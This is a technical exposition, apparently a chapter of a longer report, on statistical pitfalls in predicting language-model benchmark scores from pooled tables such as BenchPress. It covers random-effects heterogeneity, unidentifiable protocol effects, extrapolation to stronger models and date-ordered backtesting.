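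$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

If two runs on the same 500 questions have 20 disagreements in each direction, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.3 points. Treating the runs as independent samples at a score of 50% would give a standard error of 3.2 points, which is too large to reliably detect a real shift of three points.

The alternative values in the BenchPress release can provide pairs of scores from different sources, but copied scores need removing first because they make the sources look more alike than they are. The remaining pairs may still be unrepresentative, since famous models are more likely than obscure ones to have scores from several sources.

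### Residuals by source

Most cells in a pooled table have only one score, so there is no second source to compare it with. The next best comparison is with the predictor's estimate. The residual is the predicted score minus the observed one, and it should come from a fit that excluded the source being checked. Otherwise, the predictor's ability estimates for the models that source tested will include part of the effect of its protocol, which makes the residuals too small.

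Plotting residuals against predictions, with one panel per source, shows whether a source is consistently high or low and whether its errors change along the scale. A calibration line for each source puts numbers on both patterns:

$$y = a_s + b_s\,(\hat y - \bar{\hat y}_s),$$

where $y$ is the observed score, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar{\hat y}_s$ the average prediction for source $s$. A well-calibrated source has a slope $b_s$ of 1 and an intercept $a_s$ equal to its average prediction. Here are two invented sources for which the predictor made the same three predictions.

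| | Source 1 observed | Source 2 observed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted 40 | 35 | 50 |
| Predicted 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Predicted 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Mean error | 5 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.5 |

Subtracting five points from every prediction would correct the errors for Source 1. Source 2 has a mean error of zero, but the predictor is ten points off at both ends. Subtracting the average prediction in the formula makes the intercept easier to interpret. Without that step, Source 2 would have an intercept of 30, the expected score for a model predicted to score zero. For percentages close to 0 or 100, fitting the line to logits works better.

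A source's large residual may come from an unusual protocol or from the selection of models it covers. Debray and colleagues describe a medical example, the IMPACT database, which combines 11,022 patients with head injuries from 15 studies. The studies differed in their protocols, how they defined outcomes and when they measured them. Some trials also had lower mortality, possibly because they had excluded the most severe injuries. Similarly, a leaderboard might have unusual residuals because it lists only small open models. Comparing its residuals with those of other sources on similar models would help separate the two explanations.

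### Random effects across held-out sources

The mean errors of the held-out sources will differ by chance, even if all the sources used the same protocol. A random-effects model separates this chance variation from real differences. De Jong and colleagues use it to pool a medical model's performance across held-out hospitals or studies. It also works for any other statistic with a standard error, including calibration slopes.

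Let $e_s$ be the mean error for source $s$ and $v_s$ its squared standard error. The model is

$$e_s = \theta_s + \varepsilon_s, \qquad \varepsilon_s \sim N(0, v_s), \qquad \theta_s \sim N(\mu, \tau^2).$$

Here $\theta_s$ is the mean error we would measure with unlimited data from source $s$, $\mu$ is the average of $\theta_s$ over all sources, and $\tau^2$ is the between-source variance of $\theta_s$. As before, the standard error should come from resampling whole AI models.

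Cochran's Q measures how far the errors of $k$ sources scatter around their weighted mean $\bar e$:

$$Q = \sum_s w_s (e_s - \bar e)^2, \qquad w_s = \frac{1}{v_s}, \qquad \bar e = \frac{\sum_s w_s e_s}{\sum_s w_s}.$$

If the sources don't really differ, Q is about $k-1$ on average. A common estimate of the between-source variance converts the excess into squared score points:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{\sum_s w_s - \sum_s w_s^2 / \sum_s w_s}.$$

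I squared expresses the same excess as a share of the total:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}.$$

Both are set to zero when Q is below $k-1$. The 95% prediction interval for the true mean error of a new source is approximately

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2},$$

where $t_{k-2}$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t-distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom and $\hat\mu$ is the average error with weights $1/(v_s + \hat\tau^2)$.

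Suppose that leave-one-source-out validation gives the following results for five sources, each with a standard error of 1 point.

| Source | Mean error | Distance from the average of 1 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | −3 | −4 | 16 |

All the weights are 1, so Q is the sum of the last column, 46. If the sources differed only by chance, Q would be about 4 on average and would exceed 9.5 only one time in twenty. The between-source variance is $(46-4)/(5-1) = 10.5$, so the between-source standard deviation is 3.2 points. I squared is 42/46, or 91%.

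The same five numbers give three very different intervals, depending on the question.

| Quantity | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Mean error, if all sources share one true error (common effect) | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Average true error over all sources like these | −3.2 to 5.2 |
| True mean error for one new source | −10.4 to 12.4 |

The common-effect interval is $1 \pm 1.96/\sqrt{5}$. It contains only one of the five errors used to compute it, a clear sign that the common-effect assumption is wrong. The middle interval uses the Hartung-Knapp method, which de Jong and colleagues prefer for averages. The last interval, $1 \pm 3.18\sqrt{10.5 + 2.3}$ with 3 degrees of freedom, is the relevant one for someone about to use the predictor on a source outside the table. An interval for a single score would be even wider. A report that gave only the mean error of 1 point and the first interval would make the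 predictor look about ten times more dependable for a new source than it is.

I squared is easy to misread because it is a share of the variation and has no units. If every error and standard error in the example were ten times smaller, I squared would still be 91%, but the prediction interval would run only from about −1.0 to 1.2 points. Collecting more scores from each source also pushes I squared towards 100%, because the chance variation shrinks while the real differences stay the same. $\hat\tau$ and the prediction interval are much more useful for deciding whether a predictor is good enough.

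Random-effects weights also stop one large source from dominating the result. Extra scores make the estimate of a source's error more precise, but they don't make the source more typical of others. If two sources have standard errors of 0.5 and 2 points, a common-effect average gives the first 16 times the weight of the second. With random-effects weights and a between-source variance of 10.5, the ratio is only 1.35.

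Debray and colleagues consider the word "validation" misleading because it suggests a yes-or-no answer, when the aim is to measure performance. The example supports this view, since a predictor with these results might be acceptable for sorting models into broad groups but useless for choosing between two models three points apart.

### Why five sources are too few

Each source provides only one observation for estimating the between-source variance, however many scores it supplies. When the standard errors are equal, $Q v/(\tau^2 + v)$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which gives an exact confidence interval for $\tau^2$. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 94, so the standard deviation between sources could be anywhere from 1.8 to 9.7 points.

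The estimate of between-source variance also depends heavily on individual sources. It falls from 10.5 to 3.9 without Source 4. Dropping that source may be right if its records are faulty, but an error of 6 points is no evidence that they are.

De Jong and colleagues warn that no available method can estimate heterogeneity reliably from fewer than ten clusters, or when some clusters are small. They recommend two more refined estimators, restricted maximum likelihood and the Paule-Mandel method, for general use. Because the standard errors here are equal, both give exactly 10.5, so a better formula would not help. Having twenty sources with the same average and spread, however, would narrow the prediction interval to between −6.0 and 8.0 points. Most of the remaining width reflects real differences, which more data cannot remove.

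A researcher also cannot reach twenty sources by counting one developer's four release posts separately. The posts probably share a harness and a team, so their errors would be similar and the estimated variance would be too low.

### Why data cannot always separate protocol from ability

An earlier section extended BenchPress with a protocol effect, $\gamma_p$, alongside the model offset $a_m$, the benchmark offset $c_b$ and the correction $u_m \cdot v_b$. Suppose the table contains a developer's models only under its own protocol, $D$, and nobody else's models under that protocol. Pick any number $\delta$, add it to the protocol effect $\gamma_D$ and subtract it from the offset $a_m$ of each of the developer's models. The fitted value for each of their scores becomes

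$$(a_m - \delta) + c_b + u_m \cdot v_b + (\gamma_D + \delta) = a_m + c_b + u_m \cdot v_b + \gamma_D,$$

exactly as before. The other scores in the table involve neither $\gamma_D$ nor these models' offsets, so their fitted values don't change either. Every choice of $\delta$ therefore fits the data equally well. The developer's models could be excellent and its protocol harsh, or the models ordinary and the protocol generous. Statisticians call such an effect unidentifiable.

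Adding benchmarks can't solve this, because $\delta$ cancels on each one. Hiding random cells can't reveal the problem either, because the predictions for those cells don't depend on $\delta$.

The invented table from the first section has this problem. Model C's scores fit equally well if it trails Model B by ten points and the leaderboard has no effect, or if it trails by two and the leaderboard lowers every score by eight. Running Model B in maths on the leaderboard would distinguish these explanations, because the first predicts a score of 70 and the second predicts 62.

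A shared model works because its offset appears in scores under two protocols. Subtracting $\delta$ from the offset still cancels under protocol $D$, but it changes the fitted value under the other protocol, where nothing compensates for it, so only $\delta = 0$ leaves the fit unchanged.

The link can be indirect. In a diagram with a line between a model and a protocol wherever the table has a score for that combination, two protocol effects are comparable if a path of lines connects them. For example, one model might connect a developer's protocol to a leaderboard's, and another model might connect the leaderboard's protocol to a second developer's. If the diagram falls into $g$ separate parts, $g-1$ constants remain unknown after the researcher chooses a reference protocol. Long paths are unreliable because each link adds error. With the 9.3-point spread between the two MMLU harnesses,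 a path with two steps and one model at each step would have a standard error of about 13 points.

Software usually returns an answer even when no path exists. For example, a penalty on large protocol effects pulls $\gamma_D$ towards zero, so the whole difference is attributed to the models. This attribution comes from the penalty and has no support in the data. A Bayesian analysis has the same weakness, because its conclusion about $\delta$ depends entirely on its assumptions.

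A protocol effect that varies by benchmark is even harder to determine, because the models' pairs of numbers $u_m$ can also absorb part of it. If the researcher adds $\delta + w \cdot v_b$ to the protocol's effect on each benchmark $b$, and subtracts $\delta$ from the offsets and $w$ from the pairs, the fit stays the same. Since $w$ has two components, three numbers are now undetermined. Without noise, one shared model would still be enough, but only if it had scores from both protocols on at least three suitable benchmarks.

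Running the developer's models again under another protocol links the two protocols by giving paired scores for the same models. Repeating runs under the same protocol doesn't provide this link, but it measures the noise, which a researcher needs to know to interpret the pairs. Suppose that paired differences between two protocols have a variance of 20, and repeated runs under each protocol show a noise variance of 4 per score. Each difference contains the noise of two scores, so noise accounts for 8 of the 20. The remaining 12 is variation in the protocol effect between models, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

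Some links between sources in the BenchPress table may come from release posts in which developers report competitors' scores. Those scores link a developer's protocol to others only if the developer ran the evaluations itself instead of copying published numbers.

### Finding differences without labels

A researcher who doesn't know which protocol produced which score can still look for groups among the residuals by fitting a mixture model. This assumes that the residuals come from a few overlapping bell curves, for example one for scores obtained with tools and one for scores obtained without. The fitting procedure starts with a guess for each curve's centre, calculates the probability that each residual belongs to each curve, recalculates the centres using these probabilities as weights, and repeats the last two steps until the centres barely change.

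Suppose residuals come from two equally common groups, centred at −4 and +4 points, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single residual of +1 has an 88% probability of belonging to the upper group. If five independent residuals from one source average +1, and the source used one protocol throughout, the probability that they belong to the upper group is over 99.9%. Assigning whole sources to groups is therefore more reliable than assigning individual residuals, provided it is reasonable to assume that each source used a single protocol.

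Small differences are hard to detect with a mixture model. Two equally common groups with the same standard deviation form a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If the centres here were only three points apart, a histogram would show no sign of two groups, and separating them would take many residuals. The model may also fit two bell curves for reasons unrelated to protocols, such as skewed residuals or a difference between model families.

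Trippa, Waldron and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Cross-Study Validation of Prediction Methods*, sort whole studies into groups by how well they predict one another. They fit a model to a single study $s$, test it on another study $v$, and record its performance as $Z_{s,v}$. Repeating this for every pair fills a square table with an empty diagonal. They then resample the patients in each study to find out how much each entry could vary by chance. Finally, they fit

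$$Z_{s,v} = \mu_{C(s),C(v)} + \varepsilon_{s,v},$$

where $C(s)$ is the group that study $s$ belongs to. The expected performance therefore depends only on the groups of the two studies. Two studies end up together when models fitted to them perform alike elsewhere and when other studies' models perform alike on them. The number of groups is left open, through a probability distribution over groupings called a Dirichlet process.

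In one simulation, Trippa and colleagues created nine studies in three groups with different amounts of measurement error. Over 500 repetitions, their method usually recovered most of the grouping, but not all of it. Correcting the estimated grouping required moving an average of 1.63 studies to another group.

In their lung cancer example, averaging results over the three test studies would hide a large difference between them. Four studies had measured gene activity in tumours and recorded how long the patients survived. The method grouped the Director's Challenge study (299 patients) with a study by Zhu and colleagues (62), and a study by Hou and colleagues (79) with one from The Cancer Genome Atlas (90). Models fitted to the Director's Challenge data did much better on the Zhu study than on the other two, where they failed to predict survival and adding training patients made the results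 worse.

The estimated grouping had a posterior probability of only 0.44. Groupings one move away from it had a combined probability of 0.48. Putting all four studies in one group would take two moves, so its probability is at most the remaining 0.08. There is therefore good evidence that the studies differ, but much weaker evidence about which ones belong together. Trippa and colleagues leave the reason for the difference to further research.

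A group may also form for a harmless reason. In nine studies of ovarian cancer, the method gave moderate evidence that two studies differed from the rest, apparently because survival was easier to predict for their patients. Models trained on the other studies were no worse. Two studies with poor data may also form a group because both give bad predictions, even if their populations have little in common.

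To apply the method to AI evaluation, a researcher would fit a predictor to one source's scores and test it on another's. This would exclude many sources, because each needs enough scores to support a fit alone. Trippa and colleagues measured performance by how well the predictions ranked patients. On score tables, a ranking measure would not detect that one leaderboard lowers every score by eight points, so the error in points is the better choice.

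### Correlations produced by the choice of models

Real relations between benchmarks make prediction possible, but a pooled table also contains correlations that come from the particular models tested. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a correlation of 0.99 in the BenchPress table between scores on GDPval, which tests professional work tasks, and WideSearch, which tests agents that search for information. Only five models have scores on both, and all five are frontier models, the most capable of their time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the correlation to general capability, since the strongest model overall tends to score highest on both.

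A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each benchmark measures general capability plus a separate skill. If general capability has variance $V_g$ among the tested models, and each skill has variance $V_s$ and is unrelated to everything else, the correlation between the benchmarks is

$$\frac{V_g}{V_g + V_s}.$$

If the five models differ in general capability by a standard deviation of 10 points and in each skill by only 1 point, the correlation is 100/101, or 0.99. If the next models are specialists, some trained mainly for search and others for office work, and the skills vary as much as general capability, the correlation falls to 0.5. A predictor trained on the earlier models to estimate one score from the other would then make large errors on the new models, even though the benchmarks haven't changed.

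A confidence interval doesn't reveal this danger, because it holds only for future models that resemble those in the sample. For a correlation of 0.99 on five models, the usual approximate interval runs from 0.85 to nearly 1, which looks convincing.

Searching many benchmarks for the best match can also turn up strong correlations by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared every pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. For the typical benchmark, the strongest correlation with any other was 0.97 in absolute value. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach that level about 0.6% of the time. If a benchmark shares five models with each of a hundred unrelated ones, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one correlation is that strong is about 46%. Chance can't explain the whole pattern, because many of the real correlations are based on more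 models and involve related skills. Still, the risk of chance matches is a good reason to publish the number of shared models next to each correlation.

Differences between sources can also produce correlations. Suppose scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated within each source, with a standard deviation of 4 points each. If half of the models come from a source whose protocol adds 8 points to both scores, pooling the sources gives a correlation of 0.5. Calculating correlations separately by source is therefore a useful check wherever the sources are large enough.

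### Equal preparation before the test

Models can also differ in how much their developers trained them on tasks like those in a benchmark. This can look like a source effect, because a developer's models may all do unexpectedly well on the same benchmarks. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) measures the effect of giving every model the same preparation.

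The study used 61 open models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. It first tested every model, as released, on every benchmark. It then fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training examples, chose the best version using separate validation data, and tested that version on the benchmark's test questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. All the scores came from one harness, so differences between harnesses can't explain the results.

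The study measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average correlation across all 276 pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning gave the models equal preparation. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on the order of 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

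| Average rank correlation | Released models | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open, a question-answering test, with the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Between language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The last two rows are perhaps the most surprising. Before fine-tuning, benchmarks on the same subject agreed with each other barely more than benchmarks in general did, so much of the disagreement had little to do with subject matter.

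Equal preparation also simplified the table of scores, with a single component explaining 86% of the variation after fine-tuning. An earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), reports that this share rose from 69% for the released models to 85% with slightly different fine-tuning settings. This supports the suggestion that the second factor in BenchPress partly reflects preparation, but only indirectly, because the models and benchmarks are different.

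Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that fine-tuning didn't make the models artificially alike. Among models without instruction training, how well a model predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning also predicted its benchmark results afterwards, so the new rankings seem to reflect differences that already existed. But fine-tuning teaches the expected answer format along with the subject, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, and this may have raised the measured agreement. Most of the remaining benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, so the results may not carry over to agentic tasks.

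The fine-tuning method can't correct an existing pooled table. At least 47 of the 84 models in the BenchPress table are closed, and outsiders usually can't fine-tune such models freely. Fine-tuning would also change what the scores measure, and most users want to know how a model performs as released. A prediction should include the effect of preparation, which is a real property of the released model, but it should include a protocol effect only if the user will run the same protocol.

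Independent runs help to show whether a developer's advantage comes from its models or from its evaluation protocol, as Epoch AI's own runs did for the Claude models' strength in coding. If the advantage disappears under another laboratory's harness, the developer's protocol is the more likely cause, and a predictor should not apply the advantage to other sources.

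## Predicting stronger models, new benchmarks and later results

A predictor could be accurate for the models in a table of scores and badly wrong about the next model, even if every score came from one source under one protocol. New models are often stronger than any in the fitting data, and developers test them on benchmarks that were never run on older models.

### Why stronger models are harder to predict

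Suppose a benchmark has 60 ordinary questions and 40 hard ones, and no known model has solved any of the hard ones. Each known model's overall score is then exactly 60% of its score on the ordinary questions, and a regression fitted to these models will learn that rule. The regression gives the hard questions no weight, because questions every model failed can't explain differences between the models' scores.

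Now a stronger model solves 90% of the ordinary questions and half of the hard ones. Its true score is 54 + 20 = 74, but the regression predicts 54, an error of 20 points, even though it fitted every known model perfectly. Asking the new model more questions won't help, because the regression gives no weight to answers on the hard questions, where this model differs from the others.

Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, state the general condition for a predictor that relies on similar models. They place models on a map according to how similar their answers are, and the simplest version of their predictor gives a new model the score of its nearest neighbour. If $\hat y$ is the predicted score and $y$ the true one, then with high probability

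$$|\hat y - y| \le \gamma\,(\delta + 2c),$$

where $\delta$ is the distance to the nearest known model, $c$ is the error in the models' positions and $\gamma$ is how fast scores can change across the map. More known models make $\delta$ small only if some of them resemble the new one, and the proof assumes that they eventually will. A thousand more weak models would do little for a prediction about a model stronger than all of them.

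Helm and colleagues tested their method by withholding one model family at a time. On the mathematics test MATH, with four questions per new model, the method's mean error was 10.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the new model's plain average on those questions. With 64 questions, the method did worse than the plain average, with a mean error of 7.0 points compared with 3.9. Withholding a family is a fair test of predictions for unfamiliar models, but other families of similar strength stay in the fitting data, so it provides little evidence about predictions for a model that outperforms them all.

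### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, directly measured how a model's strength affects benchmark prediction. For each of 19 benchmarks, they had at least 84 models' scores on every question. They gave each prediction method the full set of scores for some models but only 50 answers from each target model, and used it to estimate the target's score on the full benchmark.

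They split the models into known models and targets in two ways. For interpolation, a random 75% were known and the rest were targets. For extrapolation, the weakest 50% were known and the strongest 30% were targets. They repeated each test 100 times. The table gives mean absolute errors in points, averaged over the benchmarks, for seven of the eleven methods.

| Method | Interpolation, 50 answers | Extrapolation, 50 answers | Extrapolation, 200 answers |
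|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Lasso regression | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Item response theory with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

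The second row is the baseline that Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing against. It picks 50 questions at random and fits a ridge regression (a regression with a penalty on large coefficients) to predict the full score from the 50 marks. In the interpolation test, it beat the plain average on all 19 benchmarks, and it also beat most methods that choose their questions carefully. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the best reduced the error by only another 0.2 points, so learning how the sample relates to the full score evidently mattered much more than choosing the sample.

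For stronger models, the same regression had almost three times the error of the plain average. Quadrupling the number of answers reduced the regression's error only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, but more than halved the plain average's error. This fits the example of the hard questions, because the regression's error comes from a rule learned on weaker models. However, the extrapolation test is harder than predicting an ordinary new release, because it leaves out the fifth of models between the weaker and stronger groups.

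On ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, Zhang and colleagues fitted the regression only to models with less than 80% accuracy. It beat the plain average for targets similar to those models, but its errors grew as the targets' accuracy rose above the fitted range. Researchers can therefore learn more by plotting errors against how far each target's accuracy exceeds that range than by calculating a single average error for "new models".

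Augmented inverse propensity weighting avoids the worst errors because it starts from the target's own average. For each target, it fits a regression that predicts the target's mark on a question from the known models' marks on that question. It then uses these predictions to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

$$\hat s = \bar s_C + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar g_{\text{rest}} - \bar g_C\right).$$

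Here $\bar s_C$ is the target's average on the $n$ sampled questions out of $N$, and $\bar g_C$ and $\bar g_{\text{rest}}$ are the average predictions for the sampled and remaining questions. Suppose a target gets 60% on 50 questions out of 1,000, and the regression predicts an average of 60% on those questions and 55% on the other 950. The sample was probably easier than the rest, so the estimate becomes 60 + 0.95 × (55 − 60), or about 55%. If the known models' marks don't help predict the target's, the regression predicts the same value for every question and the estimate is just the target's average on the sample.

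This method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in the extrapolation test, but reduced the error by only 12.6% on average. With 200 answers, the reduction was 2.3%, which would hardly justify the extra work.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether errors depend on how similar a target is to the known models. Their similarity measure compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

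$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly would agree on 68% of them if their errors were unrelated. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A target's similarity is its average similarity to all the known models. The regression baseline's errors tended to be smaller for targets with greater similarity, with a correlation below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. The errors were first adjusted for how much easier very high and very low scores are to estimate from a sample, so that doesn't explain the correlation.

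For extrapolation, the plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many answers. Its error is 3.1 points with 100 answers, against 4.0 for the best other method with 50. They write that this is true even for interpolation, but in their table the plain average has an error of 3.3 points with 100 answers, while the regression has 2.9 with 50. A laboratory evaluating a model that may be the strongest yet would do better to ask it more questions than to use a more elaborate predictor.

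These methods predict a benchmark score from answers on the same benchmark, whereas BenchPress predicts it from scores on other benchmarks. The compared method most similar to BenchPress is principal component analysis, which also fills in a table by assuming that a few factors explain it. The error of principal component analysis rose from 3.7 to 14.9 points. This is only indirect evidence about BenchPress, but it is a strong reason to test BenchPress separately on models stronger than those in its table.

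### How later information enters a test

A test ordered by release date imitates real use more closely than a split by model strength. The researcher chooses a cutoff date, fits the predictor to what was known then, and predicts results published afterwards. Even after the researcher removes the later models, later information can still influence how the table is prepared and which method is chosen.

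| Stage | How later information can enter | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Someone evaluates an old model after the cutoff | Date every score by its publication, not by the model's release |
| Conflicting values | A later correction replaces the original score | Keep the value available at the cutoff |
| Filtering | A benchmark has enough scores only because of later models | Filter again at each cutoff |
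| Scaling | A benchmark's mean and standard deviation include later models | Recalculate both from the earlier scores |
| Choice of method | The researcher picks the settings that work best on the test period | Choose them with a second, earlier cutoff |
| Revealed scores | The target's known scores include results from months after its release | Reveal only what the user would have had |

The first row matters for the BenchPress table, which includes HMMT Feb 2026, a mathematics contest held in February 2026. Suppose a researcher sets the cutoff at November 2025 and keeps every model released before then. If someone ran one of those models on the contest's problems in March 2026, the fitting data would include a score on a contest that had not taken place by the cutoff. Zeng and Papailiopoulos record each model's release date, but their published example of a score record has no date for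 the score itself. A researcher would have to recover the dates from the linked web pages, and a page that has since been edited may not show when a score first appeared.

Choosing a prediction method and then testing it requires two cutoff dates. For example, a researcher testing predictions for 2026 could fit several predictors to scores published before July 2025, compare them on scores from the second half of that year, refit the best one to everything published before January 2026, and only then look at the 2026 results. If the researcher tries another setting after seeing those results, they have become tuning data, and the test needs results from a later period.

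The researcher should report errors separately for each period. If developers abruptly change how they build models after ten quiet periods, the average error could still be reassuringly low, even though users have most reason to worry about the next such change.

### BenchPress on 27 later models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on the 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and GPT-5.1 (November 2025) that had more than 20 known scores. For each model, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier. They then revealed one, five or ten of the model's scores at random and predicted the others, repeating this with ten random selections.

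| Revealed scores | Median absolute error | Median percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points | 15.57% |
| 5 | 4.83 points | 8.40% |
| 10 | 2.57 points | 5.02% |

These medians count each revealed score as an error of zero, which lowers them a lot. Grok 3 Beta has 21 known scores, so when BenchPress receives ten of them, the reported median is about the smallest error among the eleven hidden scores.

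The distortion is smaller for models with more scores. For a model with 31 scores, the average for the whole table, the median error would be about the sixth smallest of 21 real errors when ten scores are revealed, and the eleventh smallest of 26 when five are revealed. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, the medians for real predictions would be roughly 9, 6 and 5 points. This rough correction suggests that the first five scores help a great deal and the next five help much less than the published figures imply.

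Several other choices probably made the test easier than real use:

- The cutoff applied to models, so scores that someone published later for older models could stay in the fitting data.
- The benchmarks had passed a filter that counted models released up to April 2026.
- Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped hidden scores for which BenchPress had no usable prediction. These are likely to be on benchmarks that few or no earlier models had taken.
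- They revealed scores at random. A developer's first announcement is not a random selection from everything that people will eventually publish about a model.

The BenchPress evaluation left out the newest models on the grounds that predicting their scores from almost the whole table would not be a historical test. But someone predicting the next release will also use the whole table, so those models would have been the most relevant targets.

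Later models aren't necessarily stronger. Small models such as GPT-4.1 nano came out in the same months, and BenchPress could place them among older models of similar ability. The median over all targets may therefore combine easy interpolation with difficult extrapolation.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested whether fitting to more recent models improves predictions. They sorted all 84 models by release date and divided them into three equal groups. They fitted BenchPress to either the oldest or the middle group, revealed three scores for each model in the newest group, and predicted the rest. Fitting to the middle group gave significantly lower errors (p = 0.002). Part of the advantage may come from that group having more benchmarks in common with the newest models. Matching the two groups on the number of useful scores would separate this from the effect of similar ability. Either explanation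 is a reason for users to keep the table up to date.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid scores at random, stronger models were easier to predict than weaker ones. This is consistent with the extrapolation results because the table still included other strong models. GPT-5.5 is easier to predict when the fitting data includes Claude Opus 4.7 than it would be if the data included no model of similar strength.

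They have since updated the table, which offers a partial check of their choice of method. On the August 2026 version, which has 129 models and 253 benchmarks after filtering, the BenchPress method had the lowest median absolute error of 329 configurations, at 4.43 points. The new table shares many scores with the old one, and they again tested on randomly hidden cells, so the result supports the choice of method more than it supports predictions about the future. Anyone could now run a much better test by fitting BenchPress to the May 2026 table and predicting the scores first published between then and August, leaving out older results that the collectors had missed.

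### Predicting from saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum. Such scores can't show how much better one model is than another, so they are of little use for predicting results on harder tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether the models' transcripts, the full records of how they reached their answers, still contain this information.

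The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as references for predicting the next. They called a question saturated if the three most capable reference models all answered it correctly. Each prediction method received only correct transcripts on saturated questions, so it couldn't use the mistakes of the target, the model being predicted. It then had to estimate the target's capability on the remaining, harder questions. The researchers measured this capability with item response theory.

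The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The baseline gave every target the average capability of the reference models.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 |
| A language model compares pairs of transcripts | 0.26 |
| Simple features such as transcript length | 0.86 |
| Numerical representations of the text (embeddings) | 1.01 |
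| A language model scores one transcript at a time | 1.01 |

Pairwise comparison reduced the squared error by a factor of 5.3 and was the only method that did significantly better than the baseline. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.5 units of capability for pairwise comparison and 1.2 for the baseline. In the simplest form of item response theory, these errors would mean predicting a 62% or 76% chance of success on a question where the true chance is 50%.

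The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress between one half-year and the next. A baseline that adds the usual half-yearly improvement to the reference average would be a fairer comparison for any method meant to predict new models' results.

The researchers also tested earlier periods for science and mathematics, covering five half-years in each field from early 2024 to early 2026. Pairwise comparison failed to beat the baseline in four of these ten tests, three in mathematics (early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026) and one in science (late 2024). The early 2026 failure falls within the period of the main test, where the average over four fields hides it.

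The early 2025 period is the most instructive because it brought the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Judges from late 2024 underestimated them. A random split would have put some reasoning models among the references, which would probably have hidden the underestimation. Only a test ordered by date could show what happens when the references contain nothing like the new kind of model.

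The method also depends on access to the transcripts. When the researchers removed the models' reasoning, the squared error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Many developers of closed models don't release this reasoning in full, so the main test used mostly open-weight reasoning models. The method may do worse on the closed models that make up more than half of the BenchPress table.

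### Forecasts from a text description

BenchPress can't predict scores on a benchmark that nobody has run. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such scores from a written description. Their dataset, EvalCast (called PRECOG in an earlier version), contains 2,290 scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 1,519 papers, all converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

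A language model wrote a description of each test, using the paper that introduced the dataset and the paper that reported the score. The description covers the task, the data, the scoring rule and, where the papers give them, details such as the prompting method and the use of tools. The forecaster's input therefore includes much of the protocol, which BenchPress is never given.

Park and colleagues removed dataset names and numerical results from the descriptions so that a forecaster couldn't look up or recall the answer. They checked 60 descriptions by hand and found that one still identified its dataset and none revealed the score. Removing the name may not be enough for a famous benchmark, since a model could recognise MMLU from a description of a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. The descriptions also lost some detail, averaging 3.94 out of 5 for preserving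 it.

| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, 2023–24 papers | Mean absolute error, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the test scores | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of the most similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

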